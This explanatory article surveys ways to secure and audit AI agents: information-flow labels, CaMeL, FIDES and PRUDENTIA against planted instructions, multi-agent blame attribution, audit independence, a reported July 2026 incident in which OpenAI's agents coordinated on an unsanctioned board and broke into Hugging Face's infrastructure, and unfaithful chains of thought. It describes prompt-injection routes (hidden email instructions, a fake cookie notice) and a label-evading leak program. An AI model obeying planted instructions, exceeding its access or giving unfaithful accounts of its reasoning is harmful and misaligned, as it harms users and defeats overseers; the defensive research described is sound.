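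Reruns can also mislead. If two emails contain the same instruction, deleting only one may not change the agent's behaviour, even though the agent was following that instruction. Reruns also estimate how often an instruction changes the agent's behaviour, which doesn't establish that it did so in the run under audit.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, by Siddiqui and colleagues, that removes the influence instead of measuring it. The method identifies which messages affected a model's reply, then generates the reply again from those messages alone. The new reply was about as useful as the old one, and it can't depend on the messages that were left out.

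### Labels that spread

A system can also assume, as the worst case, that everything a model reads influences everything it writes afterwards. In the approach Costa and colleagues describe, each piece of data has a label, "trusted" or "untrusted". The model's output is untrusted if anything in its context, the text in front of it, is untrusted. Secrecy labels list the people who may read something. If only Ann and Ben may read one document and only Ben and Cara may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

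A rule can then forbid any call with real consequences unless the whole context is trusted. In this example, the payments agent has to pay invoice B and book Friday's budget meeting.

| Step | What happens | Label of the new data | Label of the context | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user gives the agent both errands | trusted | trusted | – |
| 2 | The agent looks up North's account in the supplier database | trusted | trusted | allowed |
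| 3 | The agent opens North's email with invoice B | untrusted | untrusted | allowed |
| 4 | The agent proposes to pay North $18,000 | untrusted | untrusted | blocked |
| 5 | The agent proposes to book the meeting | untrusted | untrusted | blocked |

The meeting has nothing to do with the email, but nobody can show that the email didn't affect what the model wrote in step 5, so the label applies. Researchers call this spread label creep. If the agent had booked the meeting before opening the email, the rule would have allowed it.

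Costa and colleagues measured how label checks affect task completion on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. With the checks on, the share of tasks an ordinary agent completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking, from 93.3% to 20.0% in Slack and from 75.0% to 37.0% in office work. It hardly fell in travel, because the policies let many of the travel tools run in an untrusted context.

Dividing the work among several agents, each with its own context, slows the spread of sensitive labels. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this without a language model, using random tasks of up to 20 tool calls. The researchers counted the calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Connecting agents directly helped most, because messages then didn't pass through a third agent and label it too. Keeping the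 sensitive tools with a few agents also helped. No arrangement fully stopped the spread, and the researchers conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. Their count only approximates lost work, since a labelled call doesn't always break a rule.

Finer labels might also help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes labels that record how much information an output carries about each source. It also raises the problem of deciding which parts of a context to label separately when the model reads them all as one stream.

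### CaMeL: planning before reading

Label creep does most harm when untrusted text reaches the model that chooses the tool calls. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed keeping it out by using two models, one that plans without seeing untrusted text and one that reads such text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this idea. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The planning model sees the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For invoice B, it might write:

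```
email   = read_email("invoice B")
amount  = reading_model("What amount is due?", email)
account = look_up_account("North")
answer  = ask_manager("B", amount)
if answer == "approved":
    send_transfer(account, amount)
```

An interpreter then runs the program. It passes the email to the reading model, which returns only a value. The interpreter records where every value came from and who may read it, and before each tool call it checks these records against the company's policies. For example, a policy could block a transfer unless the account number came from the supplier database.

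An instruction hidden in the email can make the reading model return the wrong amount, but it can't add a second transfer to the program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The user's request and other trusted information fix in advance which calls can follow which results, but untrusted data can still determine which branch the program takes.

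This is weaker than non-interference. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show how a secret can slip past CaMeL's labels. In a slightly adapted version of their example, the bank balance is secret:

```
rich = True
temp = True
if balance > 1000000:
    temp = False
if temp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "rich")
```

If the balance is high, the program sets "temp" to False, and CaMeL marks "temp" as secret. The program then skips the line that changes "rich", so "rich" stays True and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, "temp" stays True and public, "rich" becomes False, and no email goes out. The outsider therefore learns whether the balance exceeds a million. CaMeL doesn't detect the leak because it labels only the assignments that run, and this leak comes from an assignment that the program skipped.

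An attacker would struggle to get such a program written, because the planning model doesn't read the attacker's text. The leak matters mainly as evidence that CaMeL's tracking is unproven. Garby and colleagues prove a probabilistic form of non-interference for LLMbda, their own small programming language for agents. The result holds for every program in the language, including agents that write and run code, and a proof checker has verified the theorems. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. A programmer can also relabel untrusted data as trusted, but only through an explicit command that a reviewer can find in the code.

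### FIDES: hiding results in variables

FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, plans one tool call at a time. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the data. To learn about the contents, it can ask an isolated model a question and restrict the answer to yes or no. A company may decide that a yes-or-no answer holds too little information to carry an attack and let the agent act on it. The planning model can also open the variable, but then its context becomes untrusted.

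Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce explicit secrecy, which stops the agent from copying secret data into a public place. An outsider may still infer something about that data from the agent's choice of calls. They consider non-interference too strict for practical use, because it would in effect ban publicly visible actions once the agent has read anything secret.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with its own system, NeuroTaint, which tracks influence at a finer grain. In 40 scenarios where untrusted text affected which actions the agent chose, FIDES flagged 17 and NeuroTaint flagged 37. In 140 others where nothing untrusted had spread, FIDES wrongly flagged 94 and NeuroTaint one. But NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 harmless scenarios in which several sources overlapped, while FIDES flagged nine. The scenarios come from NeuroTaint's developers. An attacker may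 also be able to fool a tracker that relies on a model's judgment. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that patient attackers can always find a way around a probabilistic component.

### How much work the agent still completes

On AgentDojo, FIDES with its checks on stopped every attack that Costa and colleagues counted as real. The ordinary agent without checks had fallen for 152. These are the shares of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody attacked them:

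| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered some of the performance lost to label creep, except on travel tasks, where GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1 model, its travel score rose to 68%.

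Critics of such designs can point out that people want agents because agents act on what they read. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it, for instance by paying the bill it contains. FIDES blocks the payment once the agent has read the file. CaMeL's planning model has to write the program before it has access to the file's contents.

Later measurements don't support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL's task performance is comparable to that of unprotected agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to every agent in teams that handle industrial maintenance data and other professional tasks. Success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They had configured no policies, so the drop came from separating planning from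 reading, not from rules blocking calls. Garby and colleagues report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of tasks it completes on AgentDojo's banking suite. Their own agent, with checks always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without them, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs.

This approach is harder to apply when an agent works by looking at a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model predict every screen that might appear and write a branch for each. The average program contained 41 tool calls and 40 conditional branches, compared with about five and four on AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Attackers could also exploit the branches. Programs usually include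 a step that closes a cookie notice, so a fake notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to a malicious website without adding anything to the program.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to the comparison itself. An ordinary agent that acts without checks has no guarantee against planted instructions. If a company wants comparable security from it, a person must approve every consequential call. The fair question is then how much each design can do without asking anyone. Using the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, they obtained these results:

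| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, a person approves every consequential call | 24.3% |
| Ordinary with labels, a person approves only calls that fail a check | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

PRUDENTIA extends FIDES by giving the planning model the labels and policies, so the model can, for example, book a meeting before it opens an email. It also lets a person endorse a document instead of approving individual calls. For an email that lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. With the model o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals.

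The argument holds well for tasks in which the agent can choose its calls without reading untrusted text. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, PRUDENTIA stopped every attack without asking for any approvals, because the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post. The argument is weaker for a task like "pay the bill in this file", where somebody has to endorse the file. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve harmless calls and stop harmful ones. Someone who routinely approves requests without opening them would presumably endorse a poisoned file too, and the agent would then treat the file's instructions as trusted.

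It's also getting harder to show on benchmarks that a guarantee is worth its drawbacks. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 without any protection followed none of 949 planted instructions. They warn that this doesn't mean the model is immune, since attackers who adapted their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in a large separate test.

### One command, many effects

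These designs assume that a tool call's name and arguments describe what it does. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which uses approved maps of websites to distinguish operations on a site. The paper leaves open how to check effects that are not visible in a valid request. The problem is worst when the agent can run code. If the payments agent runs `python settle.py`, the log records a single event, but the script may pay forty invoices. A per-call rule could check only the script's name. VIGIL missed a deletion for this reason.

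An auditor could try to work out from the script what it will do, but Rice's theorem (1953) limits this. If a property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

For example, suppose a checker could always decide whether a program sends a transfer. Given any program P that sends no transfers, we could write a second program that runs P and then sends a transfer. The second program sends a transfer if and only if P eventually stops, so we could use the checker to decide whether P stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

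The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program and always answers correctly. A checker may still:

- settle many particular programs, such as a ten-line script without loops
- answer "don't know", or reject every program it can't prove safe
- handle every program in a language restricted enough to make the question decidable
- decide what a program does within its first million steps, by running it with simulated tools

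### Tools, static analysis and system logs

A company can avoid the problem by not giving the agent a shell. If the agent can pay only through a transfer tool, each payment is an event that a rule can check. But an agent that has to repair software or analyse unfamiliar data needs to run code that nobody has turned into a tool.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, applies static analysis to CaMeL's programs, examining each one before it runs. It turns the program into a finite diagram of states, labels the states with tool calls and the origins of data, and uses a model checker to test temporal rules on every path. For the program that pays invoice B, it could confirm that every path to the transfer includes asking the manager first. If a path skips that step, the checker returns it as a counterexample, and the planning model can revise the program before any tool runs. Because the whole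 plan is available, CaMeLoT can also check requirements such as "resolve or escalate every ticket before finishing", which a monitor can't settle in the middle of a run.

CaMeLoT stays within what Rice's theorem permits by accepting some false alarms. It treats a loop as if it could end after any number of rounds. If a program requests approval for three invoices in a loop and then pays them, the analysis may consider a run in which the loop ends before the first request, and so reject a safe program. CaMeL's restricted Python makes this analysis possible by excluding open-ended "while" loops. A shell script can contain such loops, start other programs or download more code while it runs, so a static check will be inconclusive far more often.

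Operating-system logs instead record what a program did. The operating system handles every request to start a program, open a file or connect to another computer, so it can log these requests however the code is written. For "settle.py", the log might record that the script read a folder of invoices and opened forty connections to the bank. The connections are normally encrypted, so the log would contain no amounts or payees.

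System logs can lack the information needed to check a rule about customers. Suppose a company forbids its agent to change a customer's address unless the customer has asked for it. The system log may record a change as "process 4127 wrote 8,192 bytes to customers.db". A database writes in fixed blocks, and one block can hold the records of dozens of customers. Process 4127 may also be the database server, which does the writing for every program in the company. To apply the rule, an auditor needs to know which customer's record changed, which field changed, and who requested it. The database can log the first two, and a tool that takes a customer, a new address and the number of the customer's request as inputs would record all three.

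Labels on files and processes would have the same problem as labels on a model's context. If a script reads one untrusted email and then writes 200 files, the system has to mark all 200 as untrusted, unless it can track individual values inside the script.

The methods work better in combination. A company can let the agent run any code in a sandbox, a closed environment without passwords or network access, and make a few typed tools the only way out. The operating system only has to block other routes out, and the rule engine checks calls to the tools, so nobody needs to predict what the code does internally. The agent could no longer install software from the internet or use services for which nobody has built a tool, and the protection lasts only as long as the sandbox holds. Gregory and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents exploited a vulnerability and broke into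 Hugging Face's infrastructure.

### A comparison at equal guarantees

A company can't tell from existing results which design would let its agent do the most work safely. Costa and colleagues, Garby and colleagues, and Peters-Gill and colleagues each prove or enforce something different, and most of the completion rates come from AgentDojo's 97 tasks. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval around a completion rate can extend ten percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that to three points would take about 1,070 tasks.

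A better test would first set a guarantee that every design must meet, for example that no text from outside the company can add a transfer or change its payee. The designs should include an ordinary agent that sends every consequential call to a person for approval. The tasks should come from records of real office work, in their natural proportions, because the results depend heavily on how many tasks resemble "do what this file says" and how many require code. Real employees should handle the approvals and endorsements during a normal working day, with some planted attacks among them. Researchers would run the test on current models and report how many tasks were completed, how often employees were interrupted and how many attacks got through.

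Companies would have little reason to let planning models read untrusted text if the isolated designs completed nearly as many tasks as the ordinary agent with far fewer interruptions. But if most real tasks needed a person's endorsement, the guarantee would depend on how carefully people read what they endorse, and a proof about the software would add little.

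## Whether responsibility can be traced across many agents

A company with many suppliers may run several payment agents at once. Suppose it interprets its rule as a daily total, so that sending one payee more than $10,000 in a day needs a manager's approval. One agent sends East $6,000 for invoice D, and another sends East $6,000 for invoice E on the same day. A checker that audits each agent's log separately sees only $6,000 in each and finds no breach, even though East has received $12,000 without approval.

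### Rules about the group

Let total₁(p) and total₂(p) stand for what the two agents send payee p in a day. If nobody has approved anything, the separate audits establish that

total₁(p) ≤ 10,000 and total₂(p) ≤ 10,000

but the company wants

total₁(p) + total₂(p) ≤ 10,000

Separate limits of $10,000 guarantee only that two agents together spend at most $20,000, or n × $10,000 for n agents. If the company gave each of its two agents a limit of $5,000, the joint limit would always hold, but an agent with a $6,000 invoice would have to ask for approval even on days when the other agent pays nothing.

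To check the actual rule, the auditor has to merge the logs and write a formula about the group of agents. The merged log needs shared identifiers. If one agent records the payee as "East Ltd" and the other as "supplier 4471", a program won't add the two payments together.

The merged log also needs a common order of events, and clocks on different computers can disagree. In 1978, Leslie Lamport defined an order that doesn't depend on clocks. One event comes before another if it happens earlier in the same process, if the first is the sending of a message and the second is its receipt, or if a chain of such links leads from the first to the second. If the manager's approval of invoice C reached the payment agent in a message before the transfer, an auditor can tell from the logs that the approval came first. If the approval went only to some other agent, the two events may have no order,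 and a check for "once before" has no definite answer.

A guardrail can also fail if both agents look up the day's total for East at the same moment, because both see zero and both transfers pass. The company can prevent this by sending all payments through one service, which updates the total before it checks the next transfer.

### Assumptions between agents

Assume-guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists developed for concurrent programs, lets an auditor check components separately and still draw a conclusion about the whole. Each component gets a contract of the kind that Xiao and colleagues wrote for an agent and its environment. For an approvals agent and a payments agent, the contracts could be:

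- The approvals agent guarantees that it reports an approval of invoice x only if a manager has approved x.
- The payments agent assumes that such reports are true, and guarantees that it makes no large transfer for x without one.

Every large transfer then has a supporting report, and every report has a manager's approval. The argument works because one agent guarantees exactly what the other assumes. It does not cover the two $6,000 payments until someone writes a contract that mentions the other agent's transfers.

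Contracts like these are hard to write for agents that talk in free text. Suppose the approvals agent writes, "The manager is happy with South's invoices as long as the amounts match the contract." The payments agent may take this as an approval of invoice C. To prevent that, the contract would have to exclude every wording that the payments agent could mistake for an approval. Nobody can list all of these wordings, because no specification defines how a language model will respond to a given sentence. The message may also contain an instruction that the approvals agent copied from an email. A typed message with fields for an invoice number and an approval number solves the problem for this contract, but agents that can exchange only typed messages can't discuss a case nobody foresaw.

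### Which agent, and at which step

A team of agents can also fail at its task without breaking any formal rule. Its developers then want to know which agent caused the failure, and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The runs from automatically generated teams have at most ten steps, while the rest, from a hand-built team of five agents called Magentic-One, have up to 130.

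An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent 84 hours finding these errors and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs when given the whole log. Showing it the log one step at a time worked best for finding the step where the decisive error occurred, but it found that step in only 14.2% of runs. On the short runs, giving it the whole log was less accurate for finding the step than random guessing. The results were more useful when combined across the Magentic-One runs, where all three prompting methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, which helps a developer decide where to start.

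Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models with a plain prompt. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used the older GPT-4o with a procedure called EMFA. The model first reconstructs which steps used which earlier results. It then traces the final error backwards, chooses up to four possible causes, and considers whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed.

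| Who&When runs | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Short | Claude Opus 5, plain prompt | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Short | GPT-4o with EMFA | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Long | Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Long | Claude Opus 5, plain prompt | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Long | GPT-4o with EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% |

As of October 2026, models on this benchmark find the right step in about half of the short runs and well under half of the long ones. The figures for long runs are imprecise. The percentages Zheng and colleagues report fit a test set of 28 long runs, so 39.3% means 11 of 28, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%.

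Some of the remaining errors come from incomplete logs, because Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 220 failures with every input, tool result and system setting. With the complete record and the task's correct answer, a model that could search the log found the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and settings, it found the right agent in 54% of runs and the right step in 17%. Letting the model also rerun the system from the suspected step raised the share of correct steps only slightly, to 33.3%.

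### What counts as the cause

Chen and colleagues also assign blame differently from Who&When. Suppose one agent misreads the account number on invoice C, a second fails to catch the error when comparing the number with the supplier database, and a third sends the money. Correcting either of the first two agents would have prevented the wrong payment. Who&When blames the agent that misread the number, because its error came first. Chen and colleagues blame the agent that should have caught the error, because the team could still have recovered until then. Both verdicts are reasonable, but a model that follows one convention scores badly under the other. A company would have to choose one and could write it down as a rule.

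Even under a fixed convention, people don't always agree on the point of failure. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators independently chose the same point in 396 of 536 multi-agent cases (74%). *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) calls the task "inherently ambiguous" for long runs and settles its labels by majority vote.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replaced opinion with measurement. They took failed runs of a single coding agent, restored the agent's computer to its state after a given step, and let the agent continue many times from there. The share of continuations that succeed estimates V(t), the chance of success after step t. The loss at a step is:

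drop at step t = V(t − 1) − V(t)

If the agent's chance of success is 60% before a step and 10% after it, the step accounts for a drop of 50 percentage points.

The team needed 15,576 continuations to find where the chance of success fell most in 47 failed runs. Four leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, then read the same runs to locate the first mistake, and only seven of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. At 66% of the steps they picked, the chance of success didn't fall at all. Restarting the agent at the measured step raised its expected success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting it at a step picked by a model lowered the rate by 3 to 8 percentage points.

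These results count against using such labels to repair agents. They are weaker evidence about responsibility, because V measures each step against the agent's own habits. If an agent misreads account numbers nine times out of ten, its chance of success is already low before it opens the invoice and hardly drops when it misreads the number, but an auditor would still blame the misreading. The experiment also tested only one agent working alone, and replaying the recorded commands reproduced the original run exactly in only 74% of the runs the team tried.

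### Identity and delegation

Before an auditor can blame an agent, the record has to show which agent acted and who told it to. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues describe an agent that hands a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service. The log records the second agent's call, but not where the task came from or that this agent picked the skill during the run. They propose measuring the share of actions for which the record contains the whole chain, from the user through agents, skills and tools to the service, including any human approval.

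For the payments to East, a delegation record could look like this:

```
D1  clerk          -> planning agent   pay this week's invoices, up to $50,000
D2  planning agent -> payment agent 1  pay invoice D, up to $10,000   from D1
D3  planning agent -> payment agent 2  pay invoice E, up to $10,000   from D1
```

Both transfers descend from D1, so a program can add them up. It can also check that no agent has passed on more authority than it received. The auditor learns that the planning agent divided the work, but not whether it did so to stay below the approval threshold.

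The entries are of little use if any agent can write them in another's name. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore favour tool calls that carry an agent identifier and a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. A signature proves only which key signed the call. If the company replaces the model behind payment agent 1, the new model uses the same key but may behave differently, so the record should also name the model version and its instructions. Copies of one model can also hold different keys, so a rule that one agent must approve a payment and another must make it gives little protection if both run the same model and miss the same errors.

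Nian and colleagues note that existing work on authenticated delegation deals with who is permitted to act. How to determine who caused an outcome remains largely open, and when several agents contribute jointly, their influences form a network rather than a chain.

### When only the text is left

Sometimes an auditor has neither a log nor a delegation record, for instance because somebody pasted the agents' joint report into an email. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes building the record into the text. Its method, Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), gives each agent a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of the next word or word fragment as the agent writes. Readers would not notice the shift, but over a long enough passage the word choices fit that agent's key better than the other agents' keys. An auditor who holds all the keys slides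 a window along the text, scores the words inside it against each key, and notes where the best match changes.

With four to six agents, IET attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which were given only the text, never exceeded 33%. The team also removed the agents' names from the Who&When logs and had a model look for the agent at fault. Without IET, the model identified that agent in at most 4.2% of cases. With IET, it did so in 21.5% to 24.5%, well below the 33% to 54% it reached on logs with names.

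IET works only if every agent's developer installs it beforehand and gives the auditor the key. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the paper does not address deliberate forgery. IET also identifies only which agent wrote a passage. If a report to the manager omits that South's bank details have changed, IET can identify the agent that wrote the report, but that agent may never have received the information.

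### Grading the independence of an audit

Anyone who receives such an audit needs to know how far to trust it. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have falsified the evidence. Traditionally, auditors have been classed only as independent or not.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence withstands |
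|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited party reviews itself | Nothing; it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Changes by the agent, but not by the provider that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Later changes, because an outside witness holds a fingerprint of the log |
| 3 | An auditor that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | False entries from the start, because protected hardware produces the record |

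For shared components, an auditor that runs on the same model as the agent gets 0, while a rule engine or a person who repeats the check gets 3. The whole audit gets the lowest of its three grades, so an outside auditor with full access who relies on the agent's own account gets 0 overall.

The grade for components rests on a model that reliability engineers use for backup systems that fail together. Let γ be the probability that a shared component makes the agent and every auditor miss a fault for the same reason, and let q be the probability that an auditor misses it otherwise. The probability that k auditors all miss it is:

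γ + (1 − γ)q^k

If γ is 20% and q is 30%, one auditor misses the fault 44% of the time and three auditors all miss it 22% of the time. Adding more auditors cannot bring that rate below 20%.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that a conventional internal audit, using a company team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs, would reveal 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They chose the values behind this figure, including a 60% chance that the team reports what it finds, so it illustrates their argument but does not measure any real audit.

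Evidence can be incomplete even when nobody has altered it. A company that records public web pages found that 74 of its records stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most its program would read. A signature on such a record would be valid, even though the record covers only the beginning of the page. Under the protocol, every important record should therefore state whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what it leaves out.

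### Reconstructing the July 2026 incident

The largest public attempt to work out what a group of agents did followed the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records: two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

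Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI defined as in scope. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 29 working weeks to read them all, not counting the transcripts of the agents' own work.

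The investigators worked from OpenAI's records of the board and from the agents' transcripts, which included written reasoning. They used language models to sort and summarise the material, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident. METR reported that one summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators had another model review the case, and its review suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious. They found no sign that either model had lied.

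noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. About 700 agents took part in the attack itself, but any such count depends on whether taking part means acting, contributing an idea, or just reading the plan.

Other questions remained unanswered because the investigators had limited evidence. Their report focused mostly on the one week, although there had been earlier incidents. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't query it or test what it would have done in slightly different circumstances. They twice returned to review more data because the earlier datasets had gaps.

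On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, records that OpenAI controlled would get a 1 for evidence. Findings that rest only on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading would get a 0 for shared components, and therefore a 0 overall. Findings that a person checked against the transcripts would score higher.

### Better records or better readers

Some researchers conclude from such cases that better records are needed. Nian and colleagues argue that nobody can hold an agent system accountable unless it preserves the evidence. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent researchers. With shared identifiers and delegation records, a program can add up the payments to East as easily for 1,200 agents as for two.

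Others put more hope in having models read the messages. The investigators could not have learned from any set of fields what a message on the board proposed or whether the agent that answered was agreeing, and people can't read 70,000 messages in six days. The experiments support both sides. Complete records nearly doubled the share of steps that Chen and colleagues' method found, but on Who&When, newer models achieved a larger gain than complete records did, while still using the old, incomplete logs.

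Researchers could compare ways of tracing failures directly by planting errors. They could change one account number or drop one sentence at a known step, and keep only the runs in which the team fails with the change and succeeds without it. They would then know the cause without annotators, although natural errors may be harder to find. They would give the same runs to several reviewers, including a program, models from the agents' own family and from others, and people with and without a model's summary. Each would review the runs with plain logs and with full delegation records. If people with a summary missed errors that people found without one, companies would need to test their reviewers before relying on them, even if the records were good.

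## Whether a model's reasoning or weights can be checked with logic

Suppose an audit has established which agent sent South the $9,000. The company may still want to know why the agent did it and whether it would do it again. The trace of tool calls doesn't settle either question, but an auditor may also have the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If the company runs an open-weight model, the auditor may also have its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

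### Checking written reasoning with a solver

A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. *Logic-LM* (2023) was an early way to bring a solver into this process. A language model translates the problem into a symbolic language, a solver derives the answer, and an interpreter translates the answer into English. The solver does all the reasoning, so the answer is sure to follow from the formulas, but the model may have translated the problem incorrectly.

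An auditor usually faces a different task, because the model has already reasoned in English. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, check such reasoning one step at a time:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula.
2. A solver tests whether the formula contradicts the statements accepted so far. If it does, the step fails.
3. If the accepted statements imply the formula, the step passes.
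4. Otherwise, a model looks for missing premises in the source documents or in common sense. The step passes if these premises are consistent with the accepted statements and make the formula follow. If they don't, the step fails as "ungrounded".

In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step in the chain is that Charlie is at most 18. None of the accepted statements is about age, so a model supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the step passes. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies also passes, because the source document grants the benefit to anyone under 21 who lives with a parent.

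According to the paper, the solver would have found a contradiction if the chain had claimed that Charlie was at most 15. But that claim doesn't contradict the premise as written, because a person who is at most 18 may also be at most 15. The step would probably fail as ungrounded instead. An auditor should treat these failures differently, because a contradiction shows that something in the reasoning or its translation is wrong, while an ungrounded step may only mean that the model didn't find the right premise.

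The solver also can't check whether a premise is true. A model could justify a step with any claim that makes it follow, so VeriCoT can use a language model to judge the premises. On tax-law questions, the judge accepted 93.5% of the premises drawn from documents and 83.9% of those from common sense.

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The last column of this table follows from the other three.

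| Questions | Chains that passed | Correct answers, all chains | Correct answers, passed chains | Correct answers, failed chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Biomedicine | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |

For logic puzzles, a pass is good evidence that the answer is right. For biomedicine and tax law, most chains failed, but their answers were right almost as often as those of the chains that passed. Either Claude often reached the right answer by bad reasoning, or VeriCoT often failed to formalise good reasoning. Finding out which would require people to read a sample of the failed chains. Without the search for premises, pass rates were between 0.6% and 3.3%.

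When the model tried again with VeriCoT's feedback, the pass rate rose by an average of 46% in relative terms. The team also trained a smaller model on reasoning chains that had passed. Such training is useful if the argument is the product, as in a legal opinion. But a model can learn to write arguments that a solver accepts without using those arguments to reach its answers.

### Valid reasoning that doesn't explain the answer

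An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. A chain of thought is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. Suppose the payments agent writes the following before it pays South:

1. The contract makes $9,000 payable once South has delivered.
2. South has delivered.
3. Therefore $9,000 is due.

Both premises are true and the conclusion follows, so a solver would accept every step. But the chain is unfaithful if the agent was obeying the hidden instruction in South's email and would have paid even if South had delivered nothing. In that case, the reasoning "The email tells me to pay, so the money is due" would have been faithful but invalid.

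Even an accurate translation of a model's reasoning into logic won't reveal the real cause of its answer if the reasoning leaves that cause out. To find it, researchers have to change the input and see whether the answer changes. In a common test, they add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, DeepSeek R1's reasoning mentioned the hint in 39% of such cases.

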